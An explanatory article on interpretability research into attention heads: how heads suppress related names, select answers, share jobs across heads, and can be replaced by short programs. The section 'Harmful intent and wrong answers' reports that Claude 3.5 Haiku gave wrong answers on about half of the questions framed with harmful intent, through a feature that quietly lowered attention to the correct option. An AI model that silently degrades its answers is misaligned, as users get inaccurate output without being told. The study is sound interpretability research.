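Another head attends mostly between names of places and people. The examples from ordinary text showed no obvious rule. In one example, the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head attends to names that don't belong with the current one.

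They tested this with 185 sentences that list five cities and end with "are all cities in" and a country. Four of the cities were in that country and one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. A random choice would pick the foreign city 20 per cent of the time.

The head's weights explain this result. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way (1), at right angles (0) or in opposite directions (−1). With averages subtracted, a country and its own cities have a mean similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream. The head's query and key weights change this to −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. A country's own cities therefore get low attention scores, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score.

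This rule is much harder to recognise in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples are unrelated to places, and others show attention between places in the same region. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. Feature pairs linked this attention to the suppression rule. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to "a" from "chikumbuso", a Zambian charity's name that appears earlier in the text. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, cut it to 0.10.

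The other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. That is well above 0.08, as the rule predicts, but far below 0.87, so much of the head's attention from "Ivory" must have another cause. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places. The 98 per cent is strong evidence of how the head treats lists of cities, but it doesn't measure how much of its activity on ordinary text the rule explains.

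### Answer selection without multiple-choice questions

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. A small group of heads attended to the correct option and copied its letter to the end of the prompt. On the key side, their attention scores depended on a "correct answer" feature at that option. On the query side, the scores depended on a constant bias and on features that are active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. Because of the constant bias, the heads tend to attend to correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the model has to answer such a question.

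When Luger and colleagues examined one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text, its strongest examples contained no multiple-choice questions. The head's query, key and output vectors formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters. The head copied content in every example they analysed, but the features that determined where it attended varied with the type of text. For example, the features marking the content that the model was about to repeat differed between a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers.

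These features could serve many similar jobs or one general job. To find out, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and checked which other features ended up nearby. The closest ones marked relevant content in other situations, even though they were almost at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most closely linked to a year feature were all about years.

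Their best guess is that the head only finds content that the model is about to repeat, but they aren't fully convinced. They analysed only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest. McDougall and colleagues described head 10.7 of GPT-2 small precisely enough, as copy suppression, to measure how much of the head's effect the description explained. "Finds relevant content" would fit almost anything a copying head does, so many consistent examples wouldn't be strong evidence for it.

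### Harmful intent and wrong answers

A study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows what feature pairs can add when researchers already know which heads matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the study's two-option multiple-choice questions. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model answered 62 correctly (48.1 per cent).

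The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93 per cent of cases, so the statement did not usually change which answer the model represented as correct. However, the answer-selection heads often attended more to the wrong option, so the errors did not come just from a later component reversing the heads' choice.

The feature pairs showed what was interfering with the heads. At the end of the prompt, a feature that Anthropic calls "refuse and redirect" was active. On other text, it responds when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It lowers the attention score of any position with an active "harm detection" feature. Some invented scores show how this can change the answer:

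| Pair of features (query side × key side) | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Answer needed × correct answer | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Refuse and redirect × harm detection | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Of the attention that the head divides between the two options, the correct answer's share falls from 88 per cent to 45 per cent when the second row is added. The correct answer loses more attention because it would help with the harmful plan.

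Anthropic tested this by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model runs. Subtracting "refuse and redirect" raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 per cent, or about 120 more correct answers. Subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, so the feature acts mainly by changing where those heads attend. Its interaction with "harm detection" was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features, while its interaction with "correct answer" was negligible.

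Accuracy under harmful statements is about chance. If the model reliably identified the right answer and then chose the other, its accuracy would be close to zero. The result fits better with a signal that brings the two options' attention scores close together, so that small differences decide between them.

The explanation is incomplete, however. In the invented example, removing "harm detection" from the right option would also restore the right answer, since the scores would be 3.0 and 0.7. In the real model, this didn't work consistently, but adding "harm detection" to the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Anthropic suggests that removal may be unreliable because several features carry the assessment of harm, so removing one leaves the others in place. Parts of the residual stream that the features don't capture also interact with "refuse and redirect".

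Head scores alone could have shown much less than the feature pairs did. Patching the answer-selection heads between prompts with and without the harmful statement would probably show that the statement's effect passes through them. But a head's output changes in the same way whether the model no longer identifies the right answer, no longer signals that an answer is needed, or suppresses attention to the right answer. Patching only the queries would narrow the cause to the end of the prompt, where many signals are mixed together. The feature pairs identified one of these signals, which Anthropic could then test by steering.

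They also led to related cases, such as lists of medical symptoms. "Refuse and redirect" interacts negatively with a feature for these lists, and the model usually responds to them by sending the user to a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. A version of the model without the later training that makes it an assistant answered all 129 questions correctly despite the harmful statements. The behaviour therefore depends on that training, though Anthropic doesn't know whether the mechanism existed before it.

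### One head with several jobs, one job across several heads

The line-width head is an argument against treating heads as the basic units of a model. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) identifies similar "general-purpose" heads in smaller models used for translation. In EuroLLM 1.7B, for example, one head attends strongly between the same kinds of words for two different problems, formality and inflection. But changing where it attends didn't affect accuracy, so this is weak evidence that the model uses the head for both.

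A researcher can test whether a head's importance is specific to one task by ablating it on several. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a head's selectivity as

selectivity = damage to the target task − largest damage to any other task

If zeroing a head lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 0.5 on the target task and by at most 0.4 on the others, its selectivity is only 0.1. Measuring selectivity guards against naming a head after one task when it matters almost as much for another. But the measure covers only the tasks the researcher includes, and few people studying line breaks would think to include a task involving years.

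A head's patching score fairly measures its effect on the tested prompts even when the head has several jobs, and only the head's label is misleading. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write along many directions, so later components can separate its jobs without help from other heads. A single MLP neuron can't do this because it writes along only one direction.

Jobs spread over several heads are a bigger problem for the scores themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found an example in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into components that each read one direction and write one direction. They trained the components so that only a few are necessary on any one text, and removing any combination of the others does little harm. Components could span all the heads in a layer, and most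 did.

In layer 1, one head is an obvious previous-token head, placing about 60 per cent of its attention on the token before. Other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a single query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended there strongly. Removing other query components made no visible difference. Ablating only the obvious head would therefore remove just one part of this behaviour. The shared component helps explain where the heads attend, but they seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, so researchers may still have to study each head separately to learn what it copies.

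Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also work together to count characters. Gurnee and colleagues found that five heads in the first layer account for 93 per cent of the variation in the count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent. Other heads detect the end of the line, each over its own range of characters left. One of them produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the sum of the outputs of three such heads differs between the two cases.

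Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied a larger set of behaviours in *Progress on Attention*, preliminary notes that Anthropic published in 2025. They trained 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature could move information along a weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

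Some loss was inevitable, because the restricted version is a special case of the unrestricted one and can't do better if both are fully trained. The size of the loss is more informative, and Jermyn and colleagues call it a moderate reason to believe that models spread features over heads. In another test, features that covered two layers together needed only about half as many active at once as separate sets for each layer, so even a whole layer may be too small a unit. Heads are still needed, because features of this kind use the heads' attention patterns and so can't explain why the model attends where it does.

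Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, are more cautious. They suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads so that no single head makes sense alone, but they know of no confirmed example in a large language model. They don't count the line-breaking heads, because each is interpretable individually. They probably wouldn't count Bushnaq and colleagues' example either, since the obvious previous-token head is easy to recognise by itself. The two positions are compatible, because Jermyn and colleagues have statistical evidence that features spread over heads, while Luger and colleagues are asking for one case worked out in detail.

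There is also evidence for attributing behaviour to individual heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weights inside GPT-2 small's heads into components and finds that, on the Mary and John task, heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.6 do roughly what Wang and colleagues said they do. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond when two things fit together, and others that respond when they don't. The same heads distinguish a yellow banana from a red one and 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. In these cases, one description of a head holds across quite different prompts.

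### Replacing heads with short programs

If heads are sensible units, we should be able to describe what each one does and replace it with that description. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried this with short Python programs. They showed a language model examples of where a head attends and asked it to write a program that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models for about $150.

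They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights:

overlap = sum of the smaller weights / sum of the larger weights

Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first. The overlap is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.54, even though the program picked the token with the most weight. On simple children's stories not used to write the programs, the best programs had a mean overlap of 69 per cent in GPT-2 small, 74 per cent in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper's appendix gives lower figures for the first two models, 61 and 67 per cent. The best program for a head was usually one written for a different head, which suggests that many heads attend in similar ways.

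Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16 per cent. Replacing 5 to 10 per cent of the heads with programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000 per cent. With 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced, the models did about as well as the originals on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

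Part of this success comes from replacing heads that do little. In GPT-2 small, a large share of the programs attend mainly to the first token. On the questions, deleting heads in the same order did almost as little harm as replacing them, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama. The perplexity results are better evidence for the programs. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-3B, programs gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level tested, while in TinyLlama they did so only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

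The programs also set only where a head attends, while the model's own weights still determine what it copies. A good match on children's stories may not hold on other text. For example, a program that links each line break to the previous one could closely match Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-width head on documents of fixed width, but leave out everything the head does with years and long words.
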